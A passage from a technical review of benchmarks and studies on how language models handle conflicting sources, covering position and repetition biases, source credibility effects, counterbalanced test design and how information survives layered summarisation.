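The answer key is a bigger problem for anyone studying cases where one source contradicts the rest. Annotators decided which answer was correct, and their most common reason was that most of the snippets supported it. A model that chose the answer in one correct snippet over the answer in nine wrong ones could therefore lose marks.

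In *ECON*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B invent alternative answers to each question and write a sentence or paragraph supporting each answer. The model under test always sees two of these texts, which conflict if they support different answers. When asked whether the texts conflicted, GPT-4 recognised 66% of conflicting sentence pairs and 71% of conflicting paragraph pairs. More than 90% of the conflicts it reported were real.

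Cheng and colleagues also varied how much the two texts disagreed. When each text contained four facts and only one of them conflicted, GPT-4 noticed the conflict 71% of the time, compared with 98% when two conflicted. Adding agreeing facts around a single conflict made almost no difference, but they added at most three.

In a separate experiment with 120 conflicting pairs, the researchers asked two Claude 3 models to answer each question and explain their reasoning. Sonnet chose one answer without a reasonable explanation in 24% of its responses, and Haiku did so in 38%. Both did this more often when one of the two answers matched the model's prior belief.

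### HealthContradict

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) combines real documents with answers based on scientific evidence, whereas ECon uses artificial evidence and ConflictingQA has no right answers. The documents are web pages from three years of the TREC track on health misinformation, for which assessors had labelled whether pages supported or opposed a treatment. The researchers paired pages with opposite stances to make 920 items on 81 questions, using each page only once. The pages average 2,347 words, so a pair contains about 4,700. This is much more text than in ConflictingQA or ECon, but each item still has only one document on each side.

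A document counts as correct if its stance matches the evidence, even if its reasoning is poor. In the published example, the correct document says that green coffee is "known to be useful for weight loss", which sounds more like an advertisement than a finding. The supporting evidence is a meta-analysis of caffeine. A model could reasonably discount that document and lose marks.

Each model had to answer YES or NO, and its score was the share of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues tested each model without documents, with only the correct document, with only the incorrect one, and with both. GPT-4o scored 77.5% without documents, 97.5% with the correct one and 64.5% with the incorrect one. With both, it averaged about 88% over the two orders, so the correct document helped it more than the incorrect one hurt it. It did better when the correct document came first. Llama 3.1 8B fell from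 78% without documents to an average of 57% with both. Meditron3-8B, which is Llama 3.1 8B trained further on medical text, fell only from 82% to 80%.

The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a model that always said "no" would score higher than Llama did with both documents. On a score that gives the two answers equal weight, GPT-4o still improved from 76% to about 85% when it had both documents.

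The 920 items are also not independent, since each question appears in about 11 of them on average. The researchers' significance tests don't account for this, so they probably overstate how certain the differences between models are.

Like the lettered answers in the TruthfulQA test, the YES-or-NO format leaves no room to mention the dispute.

### ConfRAG

*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConfRAG, a dataset of 1,814 questions in which the task is to reason about disagreement between web pages. Some questions came from GPT-4o and the rest from public collections such as Yahoo Answers, and GPT-4o selected those likely to be controversial. Google searches supplied an average of 9.58 pages per question, each about 2,025 words long. GPT-4o then extracted an answer and reasons from each page and grouped the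 pages by answer. Two people checked every grouping, and a third helped settle disagreements.

A question counts as contradictory if claims from at least two of its groups cannot both be true. By this definition, 1,037 questions (57.2%) are contradictory. Questions have two to eight groups, and most have two or three.

To save computing costs, Yuan and colleagues gave the models five random pages instead of all of them, along with the number of groups to form. If only one of ten pages disagreed with the rest, this sampling would leave it out half the time. For each group, the model had to give an answer, the numbers of the pages that supported it, and their reasons. The researchers scored these outputs in three ways.

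**Answer clustering** measures whether the model put the right pages together. The score is normalized mutual information:

NMI(U, V) = 2I(U; V) / [H(U) + H(V)]

U is the correct grouping and V is the model's. H measures how evenly a grouping divides the pages, and I measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0. In one published example, the question is whether to avoid dairy when you have a cold. Four of the five pages say there is no need, and one says that dairy may make symptoms worse. A model would score about 0.10 if it put one of the four agreeing pages on its own and grouped the dissenting page with the other three. It would score about 0.38 if it grouped the dissenting page with one of the others and kept the remaining three together.

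**Answer coverage** measures whether the model stated each group's answer. A program looks for keywords and calculates M / √(P × G), where M is the number of answers matched, P is the number the model gave and G is the number in the key. If the model gave two answers and the key had two, but only one matched, the score would be 0.5.

**Reason coverage** applies a similar calculation to the reasons. If the program fails to match an answer, the model gets no credit for the reasons behind it, even if those reasons are right.

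| | Answer clustering | Answer coverage | Reason coverage | Valid groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.133 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.370 | 0.452 | 0.151 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.178 | 0.331 | 0.105 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.161 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.147 | 0.312 | 0.083 | 31% |
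| People (150 questions) | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 | 100% |

People did better on every measure, but part of the gap in clustering comes from formatting. A grouping is valid only if it includes every page exactly once, and invalid groupings score zero. If the published averages include those zeros, GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.61 on its valid groupings, much closer to the human 0.69. That figure may overstate its ability somewhat, because the valid groupings may come from easier questions. Still, Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that formatting was not the main obstacle looks too strong, at least for clustering.

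The coverage scores have a different problem. They rely on keywords, which can miss correct answers, and this probably explains why even people scored only 0.51. In the paper's illustration, the keywords for the dairy question are "yes" and "no". A sample model response in the appendix reports both sides accurately, but its minority answer begins "Dairy may worsen congestion" and never uses the word "yes". With those keywords, it would score 0.5 instead of 1. Keyword matching can also give undeserved credit. For a question about whether children are more susceptible to radiation from electronic devices, the keywords for "yes" include "children", which most "no" answers would also contain.

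The models did better on contradictory questions than on the others. GPT-4.1's clustering score was 0.51 on the contradictory questions and 0.40 on the rest, probably because flatly opposed answers are easier to separate than answers that differ in emphasis. More groups made the task harder, and GPT-4.1's answer coverage fell from 0.48 with two groups to 0.32 with four.

These models are well behind the current ones, so the scores matter less than the design. ConfRAG gets closer to measuring disclosure than HealthContradict because the output must include every side. But an instruction to form two groups reveals that there are two positions to find, and a user asking about tarvexin would not give the model that information.

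### Answering correctly and reporting the disagreement

Suppose a user asks whether to avoid dairy with a cold, and the model reads the same five pages. It could write any of these answers:

1. "No."
2. "Sources disagree. Four find no need to avoid dairy, but one says it may worsen congestion."
3. "No. One source says that dairy may worsen congestion, but the other four find no good evidence for this."

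If the correct answer is "no", a tester who scores only the answer will accept the first and reject the second, while a tester who scores only disclosure will do the reverse. Both will accept the third.

Now suppose the lone page is right. The first answer is wrong, and the user has no reason to doubt it. The third is also wrong, but the user can look up the dissenting source. The second is still an accurate account of what the pages say. A model that silently follows the majority would give the first answer whether or not the lone page is right.

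In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Annotators labelled why the results differed, and each label has its own expected response. For example, the model should give the latest answer if some results are out of date, and describe the debate neutrally if opinions or research findings conflict.

On the 228 questions with a single correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode included that answer 91% of the time, but responded in the expected way only about 77% of the time. Models often hedged on these questions or listed several possible answers. On the 115 questions with conflicting opinions or findings, Gemini described the debate as expected in only 36% of its responses. The rest gave one viewpoint or strongly favoured one. The share that described the debate rose to 73% when Gemini first had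 to classify the type of conflict, so it was able to describe many of the debates it had left out.

Cattan and colleagues expect a model to disregard misinformation, so a response that mentioned a false claim and explained why it was wrong could fail. This rule is reasonable for their example, in which one page gives the wrong release date for a season of *Prison Break*. It would be a poor rule for a drug-safety report, where the reader may want to judge the conflicting evidence. The rule has little effect on the scores because the annotators found only five cases of misinformation.

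*Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) presents NatConfQA, a dataset built from fact-checking data on climate and health. It has 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without, which serve as controls. Annotators also labelled which answers conflict. For example, a warming of 0.45°C and one of 0.8°C can't both be right, but dogs and cats can both test positive for the virus that causes COVID-19. Separate scores measure whether a model gives all the answers, which is close to retention, and whether it says which ones conflict, which is close to disclosure. The eight models tested mostly gave answers that the passages supported, but they left others out and had trouble telling conflicting pairs from compatible ones. Some responses gave only one answer, and others wrongly reconciled conflicting answers or declined to answer.

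Search agents can also answer correctly while mishandling conflicting evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four search runs that all correctly answer "1945". In one run, the agent retrieved conflicting evidence and ignored it, and in another it cited the conflicting evidence as support. An evaluation that checks only the answer gives all four runs full marks. The paper's benchmark of 1,160 runs includes separate labels for whether the answer missed a conflict, whether it attributed each side to its sources, and whether it weighed them properly.

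### From ten documents to hundreds

The datasets differ most in how much the model has to read and how evenly the sides are matched:

| Dataset | Source of conflict | Balance of sides | Input per question | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Web pages on contentious questions | One against one | 2 paragraphs, about 730 words | Yes or no |
| QACC | Google results for factual questions | Varies; in 29% of conflicts, one answer has at least half the snippets | Up to 10 snippets | Short answer |
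| ECon | Texts written by a model | One against one | 2 sentences or paragraphs | Conflict or no conflict; in a smaller test, a reasoned answer |
| HealthContradict | Web pages on health treatments | One against one | 2 pages, about 4,700 words | Yes or no |
| CONFLICTS | Google results, labelled by type of conflict | Not controlled | About 9 extracts of up to 512 tokens | Free text with citations |
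| NatConfQA | Passages from fact-checking data | Varies; 1 to 17 pieces of evidence per answer | About 6 passages, 1,400 words | Free text |
| ConfRAG | Web pages on controversial questions | Varies; 2 to 3 pages per group on average | 5 of about 10 pages, 10,000 words | Groups of pages with answers and reasons |

The longest typical input in these datasets, about 10,000 words in ConfRAG, is only one or two percent of the million tokens in the tarvexin collection. Even when ConfRAG's five pages split four against one, the minority page is a fifth of the documents. None of these datasets can show whether a model that reports one minority page in five would also report one in 201.

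Failures on these tests probably predict performance on large collections better than successes do. A model that ignores one of two short texts is unlikely to do better when the second text is among 200 others. The failures in ECon and CONFLICTS therefore suggest that models, at least those of that generation, would also struggle with large collections. GPT-4o's 88% on HealthContradict is much weaker evidence that it would handle a large collection well, because it had only two documents to compare and could draw on information about the treatments from its training.

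Real web pages can also share a source, so a count of documents can overstate the evidence for an answer. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that traced back to the same original source. The 200 tarvexin reports are an extreme case, since they all repeat figures from one trial. Sorting the documents by answer, as ConfRAG requires, would not reveal that they share a source.

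A tester could use HealthContradict to close part of the gap. Assessors have already labelled its pages, with about 11 on each side of an average question. For each question, the tester could put one page from the correct side among 11 from the incorrect side, about 28,000 words in all, and ask the model for a short report instead of a yes or no. Swapping the sides would show whether the model treats a lone dissenting page differently when it is correct than when it is incorrect. To test one page against 200, the tester would have to find or write many more pages for the majority side.

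## How position, repetition and source decide which side is reported

When a model reports only one side of a conflict, its choice can depend on the order of the documents, the number of times a claim appears, or the source it comes from. The side it reports therefore doesn't always have the better evidence. A tester who ignores this could conclude that a model dismissed the tarvexin audit, when the same model would have used the audit if it had been at the other end of the collection.

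### The U-shaped curve

The best-known result about position comes from document collections without conflicts. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position in the list.

With 20 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. The model scored 56.1% from memory, with no passages, which was slightly better than its score when the right passage came tenth. Claude 1.3's accuracy varied much less with position, staying between 55.9% and 60.1%.

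The other passages were in order of relevance, so the models might have relied on a learned tendency to favor the top of a list. To test this, the researchers shuffled these passages and stated in the prompt that the order was random. The curve flattened slightly but did not disappear.

Twenty passages came to only about 3,000 tokens. *HELMET* (2024) extended the analysis to 128,000 tokens and found a different pattern. The models it tested generally did best with facts near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that a version of Mistral 7B lost much less information from the middle after training on questions whose answers depended on short segments anywhere in a long text.

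Researchers disagree about the cause. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a U-shape from the architecture that most language models share, and finds it in untrained GPT-2 and Qwen2 networks. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which has the same main title as the original paper, attributes the curve to training on a mixture of tasks, some of which depend on early information and some on recent information. Both could be partly right, since training can strengthen or weaken a tendency that the architecture creates. Testers have to measure each model's curve because they can't assume it is U-shaped.

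### Short passages are easier to miss

The Wikipedia passages had at most 100 tokens each, but *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of the relevant passage. It tested seven models on biomedical, mathematical and general questions. The small version of each passage contained only what the model needed to answer, and the medium and large versions added supporting material. The passage appeared among documents that did not contain the answer.

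On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 48% with the small passages, 62% with the medium ones and 73% with the large ones. Position mattered more for small passages. The model's score fell from 94% when a small passage was at the start to 33% when it was near the end, but only from 84% to 65% with a large passage. Given only the passage, the model scored 96% whether it was small or large, so the small passages contained enough information.

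Repetition, rather than length itself, may explain some of the benefit of longer passages. One published example asks for the location of a genetic variant, which the small passage gives once and the large passage gives three times. But the medium passage adds only a database query that doesn't contain the location, and passages of this kind still raised Gemini's score by 14 percentage points.

If these results carry over to contradictions, a one-line correction under a table would be easier to miss than a full audit report, and its position would matter more. So a tester comparing positions should keep the planted item's length and wording fixed.

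### The same two documents in both orders

In both of those studies, only one passage contained an answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* tests what happens when two documents give opposite answers, using the 920 pairs of web pages in HealthContradict. Each pair has one correct page and one incorrect page. Six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered YES or NO to every question twice, once with the pages in each order.

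Reversing the order of the pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, by 11 percentage points on average, although the difference for Qwen3.5-9B could be due to chance.

| Model | Correct page first | Correct page last | Answers that changed | Sided with the first page both times | Sided with the last page both times |
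|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% | 17% | 8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% | 12% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% | 22% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% | 16% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% | 7% | 5% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the published figures because each question has only two possible answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 changed their answers about equally often, but nearly all of Phi-4's changes favoured the first page, while about a third of Llama's favoured the last.

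The models' confidence was little help in spotting wrong answers. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of almost 100% when the correct page came first and almost 0% when it came last.

These are small models, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the two that use it by default. The experiment shows that order can decide which side a model picks when it must pick one, but a model writing a report might mention both.

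### Three names in one text

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, varied position and repetition together. They took 5,000-word excerpts from Wikipedia articles, about 7,000 tokens each, and inserted three statements that cannot all be true. In one version, the first statement says the capital of Xaltruvia is Fyrundell, the second says Zequarith and the third says Dralveth. In the others, the same three names answer a question about a treaty or a biological genus. Xaltruvia and the three names are invented, so no answer is correct and the models could not have learned one in training.

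Each statement appeared one, two or five times, and the researchers varied which name came first, second and third. They used seven layouts. In six, the statements were at the beginning, middle or end of the text, either back to back or separated by 5% of its length. In the seventh, they were a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The surrounding text was sometimes on a related subject and sometimes not. This produced about 1,760 texts for each of eight open models and two small OpenAI models.

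The researchers report the effects as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a model picks each of three names equally often, each name has a chance of 1/3 and odds of 1/3 ÷ 2/3, or 0.5. An odds ratio is the factor by which a change multiplies the odds. If repeating a name five times has an odds ratio of 8, its odds rise from 0.5 to 4, a chance of 80%. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio below 1 means the change makes the name less likely to be picked.

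For the open models, the researchers calculated these ratios from the probability that the model gave each name:

| Model | Odds ratio for five repetitions | Resulting chance, starting from 1/3 | Last name compared with first, start of text | Last name compared with first, end of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.2 | 91% | 0.8 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.6 | 74% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.0 | 80% | 6.2 | 10 |
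| Gemma 2 9B | 25.9 | 93% | 0.1 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.7 | 79% | 1.5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.3 | 86% | 1.0 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 97% | 0.1 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 54% | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Five repetitions raised the odds of selection in every model, by factors from 2.3 to 63. These factors apply when the statements are back to back at the start of an unrelated text and the repeated name comes first. Spreading the statements evenly through the text reduced the factor for Llama 3.1 8B from 63 to about 20. In Llama 3.3 70B, two repetitions raised the odds more than five did, by a factor of 3.6 compared with 2.3.

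Position had no consistent effect across models and layouts. When the statements were placed back to back at the start of the text (fourth column of the table), three of the eight models strongly favoured the first name over the last. When they were spaced 5% apart at the end (fifth column), all eight favoured the last name to some degree, and Gemma 2 27B picked it in 96% of texts. The abstract lists recency, a preference for later statements, among the "strong and consistent biases", but the researchers say in their discussion that the results do not show a general recency effect, and the data fit that conclusion better.

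The repetition effect also appeared when the analysis was repeated on written answers that gave only one name, with ratios from 5.9 to 181 for five repetitions. The position effects were less stable. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the ratio for the last name at the start of the text was 0.12 when calculated from probabilities and 51 from written answers. The names themselves also had an effect, although they are meaningless. In the geography version, Llama 3.1 8B gave Zequarith only 0.08 times the odds of Dralveth.

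Across the ten models, 82.6% of the written answers gave only one name, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and in 3.1% the model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. The share with one name might have been lower if the researchers had run GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on all the texts, since both consistently flagged the conflict in the 50-item trial.

### Copies and independent evidence

A claim may be repeated because many people have checked it or because many have copied it. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, compared these two kinds of repetition using GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions with about nine web paragraphs each. Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed it. The added documents were different web paragraphs in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

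Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct paragraphs did in all four models. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer on 70% of the questions with paraphrases and 63% with distinct paragraphs, and the gaps in the other models were between 6 and 12 percentage points. Distinct paragraphs changed more of Llama's answers when there were only one or two documents, but paraphrases overtook them as more documents were added.

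This is fairly weak evidence that copies are *more* persuasive than independent documents. The rates come from 200 questions, so a gap of 6 or 7 points in a single model could be due to chance. The average question also has fewer than five paragraphs on each side, so the models may have seen more paraphrases than distinct paragraphs. Still, the results suggest that the models discounted copies little or not at all.

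Repetition mattered less when the documents already disagreed. Naphade started with one document on each side and then added more to one side. The models needed more documents to change their answers, and paraphrases lost some of their effect. Distinct documents now influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, although paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on smaller models.

Early evidence also had a small advantage when each side had one document. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first.

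The models correctly identified which answer each document supported about 76% of the time, but they did especially badly when nearly all the documents supported the same answer. The tarvexin collection, with 200 documents against one, is an extreme case.

### Whose claim it is

A model might be more likely to report the tarvexin audit's finding if a drug regulator had published it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether sources have this kind of effect on 13 open-weight models. They gave each model two tables about the same fictional person, building or event, with one detail changed, such as a person's nationality. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. They ran every prompt in two versions to cancel out any preference for the first table or the first answer.

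The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social-media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But repetition could overturn the ranking. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a social-media claim that they presented in three ways:

| How the social-media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
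|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched to the social-media claim when it appeared in two identical tables, whether one user posted both or two users posted one each. They kept to the government's version when a single table named both users. Repeating the text therefore mattered much more than the number of people behind it, and one user posting twice had almost as much influence as two users.

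The models could not have worked out which table was right. The researchers repeated the basic comparison with "Can't be answered" as a third answer, but eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability of less than 10% when the tables had no named source.

Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The training minimises this quantity:

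L = λD(T(u), S(u)) + (1 − λ)D(T(u), S(r))

T is the original model and S is the copy. The prompt u contains each table once, and r is the same prompt with one table repeated. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary prompts, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table is repeated. The researchers set λ to 0.2, which gives the second term four times the weight of the first.

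Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 78% when government and social media sources conflicted, and by 79% when a government claim conflicted with an unsourced one. In the unsourced case, the model also lost about a quarter of its original preference for the government. Neither type of source had appeared in the training data, so the remedy also worked on unfamiliar sources.

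The researchers tested the remedy on only one small model, with short tables and a forced choice. The remedy also reproduces the original model's preferences, whether or not they are sensible. A model could learn to ignore copies in this way and still be unable to tell whether 200 differently worded reports rest on 200 trials or on one.

### Why a lone document is at a disadvantage

No other document repeats the claim made in a lone dissenting document, so a bias toward repeated claims puts that claim at a disadvantage wherever the document appears. The document's position can reduce this disadvantage or make it worse.

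Kurfalı and Östling's odds ratios give a rough idea of how position and repetition combine. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B has to choose between two names near the end of a text, one stated five times and the other once. If the name stated once comes last, the ratios imply that the model has about a 39% chance of choosing it. If that name comes first, the chance is less than 1%. Gemma 2 27B favors the most recent name much more strongly, and would choose a name stated once in last place about 97% of the time. These estimates combine several ratios, each with its own error.

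Results from five repetitions can't be extrapolated to the 200 reports that would be set against the tarvexin audit, especially since the effect did not always grow between two and five repetitions. But a good position would probably help the audit less than it helps a name in a short text, because even if the tester puts the audit last, the other reports fill every other position, including the start and the places just before the audit.

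A model can still report a claim found in only one document, as models often did with the false document in DRNoise, but no other document there stated the correct answer outright. The tarvexin audit is a harder case because 200 documents plainly state the opposite. A model that treats copies as confirmation would give those documents far more weight than figures from a single trial deserve.

### Balancing positions in a test

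To *counterbalance* positions, a tester arranges the runs so that every planted item appears equally often in every position. With two documents, this means running both orders. The tester should then report how often the model's answers in both runs matched the same document, whichever document came first, or whichever came last.

With 201 documents, the tester can choose five positions, such as 1st, 51st, 101st, 151st and 201st. Random placement is not enough in a small test, because ten random placements would leave at least one of the five positions unused about 48% of the time. The most thorough method is to put every item at every position in each shuffled order of the other 200 reports, which takes 125 runs with five items and five orders.

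A *Latin square* needs only 25:

| | Order A | Order B | Order C | Order D | Order E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1st | 51st | 101st | 151st | 201st |
| Item 2 | 51st | 101st | 151st | 201st | 1st |
| Item 3 | 101st | 151st | 201st | 1st | 51st |
| Item 4 | 151st | 201st | 1st | 51st | 101st |
| Item 5 | 201st | 1st | 51st | 101st | 151st |

Each run contains one item. Each item appears once at every position, and each order of the other reports is used once with every position. If the model does worse at the 101st position, that can't be because the hardest item or the most distracting order always went there. Five runs per position are far too few to measure a rate, so the tester would repeat the square with new items and new orders. Even with 40 independent runs at one position, an observed disclosure rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65%.

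The tester should publish the rate for each position as well as the average. A model that discloses the audit in 80% of runs at the first and last positions and in 30% at the three between them averages 50%, the same as a model that discloses it in half the runs at every position. The first model would do much worse than its average if the search step usually placed documents like the audit in the middle of the list.

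If the planted item contradicts just one other document, moving it also changes the distance between the two, so the tester should vary distance separately. To check whether the model prefers one figure over the other, the tester can make a second version that swaps them, so that the 200 reports give 41 patients and the lone document gives 18. The tester can also swap the two sides' source names or their languages, since language also affected the choice in Östling and Kurfalı's later study.

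Asking the model which document most affected its answer is a poor substitute for these comparisons. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on only 26% of 200 questions.

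## What survives summarising, in one pass and through several layers

Even when a model has read the tarvexin audit, it may drop the finding as it condenses the collection. A four-paragraph report on 201 documents leaves out nearly everything in them, so the model has to select what matters. In hierarchical synthesis, it makes that selection again at every merge.

### What an average coverage score hides

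*Summary of a Haystack*, a 2024 benchmark by Laban and colleagues, measures how much of a collection's content reaches a summary written in one pass. They generated the documents themselves, so they knew what each one contained. For a topic such as three students preparing for an exam, a model listed subtopics, such as managing stress, and wrote several *insights* for each. An insight is a specific statement, for example that a student uses a meditation app called Calm for 15 minutes every morning. The model then wrote about 100 documents of roughly 750 words, each containing a random selection of insights. The average collection had 62 insights and 93,000 tokens.

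The model under test answers a question about one subtopic in bullet points, with citations. Each insight gets a coverage score of 100 if the summary states it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not at all. Its citation score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall by comparing the documents cited for the insight with those that contain it. In one published example, the summary covered one insight fully, a second partly and a third not at all, for an average coverage of 50. For the second insight, it cited five documents, including four of the six that contained it, so precision was 80%, recall was 67% and the citation score was 73. The first insight's citation score was 29. The joint score multiplies each insight's coverage, as a fraction, by its citation score and averages the results, here (1 × 29 + 0.5 × 73 + 0) / 3, or about 22.

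When reading whole collections, Claude 3 Opus scored 76 for coverage and 22 for citations, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 70 and 51. Two people who saw only the relevant documents scored about 75 and 74. These models are long out of date, but the benchmark still has the same main limitation for studying a lone document.

Every insight appears in at least five documents, so the benchmark never tests whether a model keeps something that only one document contains. If 19 of 20 insights were repeated and one appeared in a single document, a model that missed only the last one every time would still have a coverage score of 95. The prompt also gives a hint, as ConfRAG's does, by stating how many bullet points to write.

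A tester could measure how coverage depends on repetition by putting some insights in one document, some in five and some in 50, and reporting coverage separately for each group. Some of the single-document insights would have to be important, because a good summary should omit most of what appears in only one document.

### Minority opinions among a thousand

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes closer to testing rare content. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Several models then summarised each set in one pass. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

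The opinions of self-described minorities scored lower than the rest in every model's summaries. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. A gap of 0.08 is roughly the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models in the researchers' main comparison.

They also used a program to find opinions whose content differed from the others, such as one arguing that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower. The two methods picked out mostly different people, which makes the similar results more convincing. When they split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

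The scoring model is a weak point because its ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), and it might give unusual or hesitant opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains. A small gap also isn't necessarily a fault, since a summary of public opinion should probably give more space to views that more people hold. The tarvexin audit, however, is important regardless of how many authors agree with it. The results suggest that models underrepresent rare content, but they don't show how often a model would drop a decisive item.

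### The survival formula

In hierarchical synthesis, an item has to survive several summaries in a row. Suppose a system merges 10,000 documents ten at a time. This produces 1,000 summaries, then 100, then 10 and finally one report, so there are four merges between a document and the report. If sₖ is the probability that the merge at layer k keeps the item, given that the item reached that layer, the probability that it reaches the report is:

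P = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄

If each of four merges has a 90% chance of keeping an item, the item reaches the report in 66% of runs, the same calculation as for the four stages before the output. At 70% per merge, it reaches the report in only 24% of runs. For it to do so in 95% of runs, each merge would have to keep it about 98.7% of the time. The 201 tarvexin documents need only three merges, so the audit would reach the report in 73% of runs at 90% per merge and 34% at 70%.

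Merging 100 documents at a time instead of ten would reduce the four merges to two, but the model would have to pick the item out of far more text each time. If a merge of ten keeps the item 90% of the time, a merge of 100 has to keep it more than 81% of the time for the change to help.

The formula also shows why layers favour repeated claims, even if no merge is biased toward the majority. Suppose five of the 10,000 documents state the same fact, each merge keeps it 70% of the time, and the five copies stay in separate branches until the last merge. Each copy has a 34% chance of reaching that merge, and if the branches are independent, at least one copy does so 88% of the time. The fact then reaches the report in 61% of runs, compared with 24% for a fact in a single document. The real difference is probably larger, because the last merge is more likely to keep a claim that appears in several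 summaries.

### Why one average rate is not enough

Raising an average survival rate to the fourth power underestimates how many items survive four merges if some items are more likely to survive than others. Suppose every merge keeps the conspicuous half of the planted items and keeps each of the others 40% of the time. The average survival rate for the first merge is 70%, which would give 24% after four merges, but the actual rate is (1 + 0.4⁴) / 2, or 51%. Something like this is likely in practice, because the same model usually does every merge with much the same prompt, so an item it keeps once will probably be kept again.

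Earlier merges can also make later losses more likely. Each summary rewords the item, and a vaguer version is easier to drop. In the first merge, the audit competes for space with nine other documents, but by the fourth it competes with the contents of 9,999. A tester should therefore save the summaries from every layer and calculate each sₖ from the runs in which the item survived the earlier merges.

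The studies below track content other than planted contradictions as it passes from one model instance to another. One includes a side experiment with planted misinformation, but none measures these rates for a planted contradiction in a hierarchy, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

### Notes written from notes

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) uses 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one game, the player must work out that two lamps show the correct settings for two dials. Eight model instances play one round each, and each leaves the next player a note of at most 300 characters. The games' designer could fit all the rules into a note of that length, and models given that note nearly always won, so the length limit is not the obstacle.

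A fact that was correct in one note was still correct in the next 87% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol. At those rates, an item would survive four merges in 57% to 63% of runs. The comparison is rough because a player may rediscover a fact that an earlier note left out, whereas a document in a hierarchy appears in only one branch. Each player also condenses only one note and one round, while a merge condenses ten summaries.

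Liu also separated the cost of summarising once from the cost of summarising summaries. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of 5, on the ten games where its chain of players did worst compared with a single player:

| What the player had from earlier rounds | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and the latest round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
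| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of playing every round | 4.24 |

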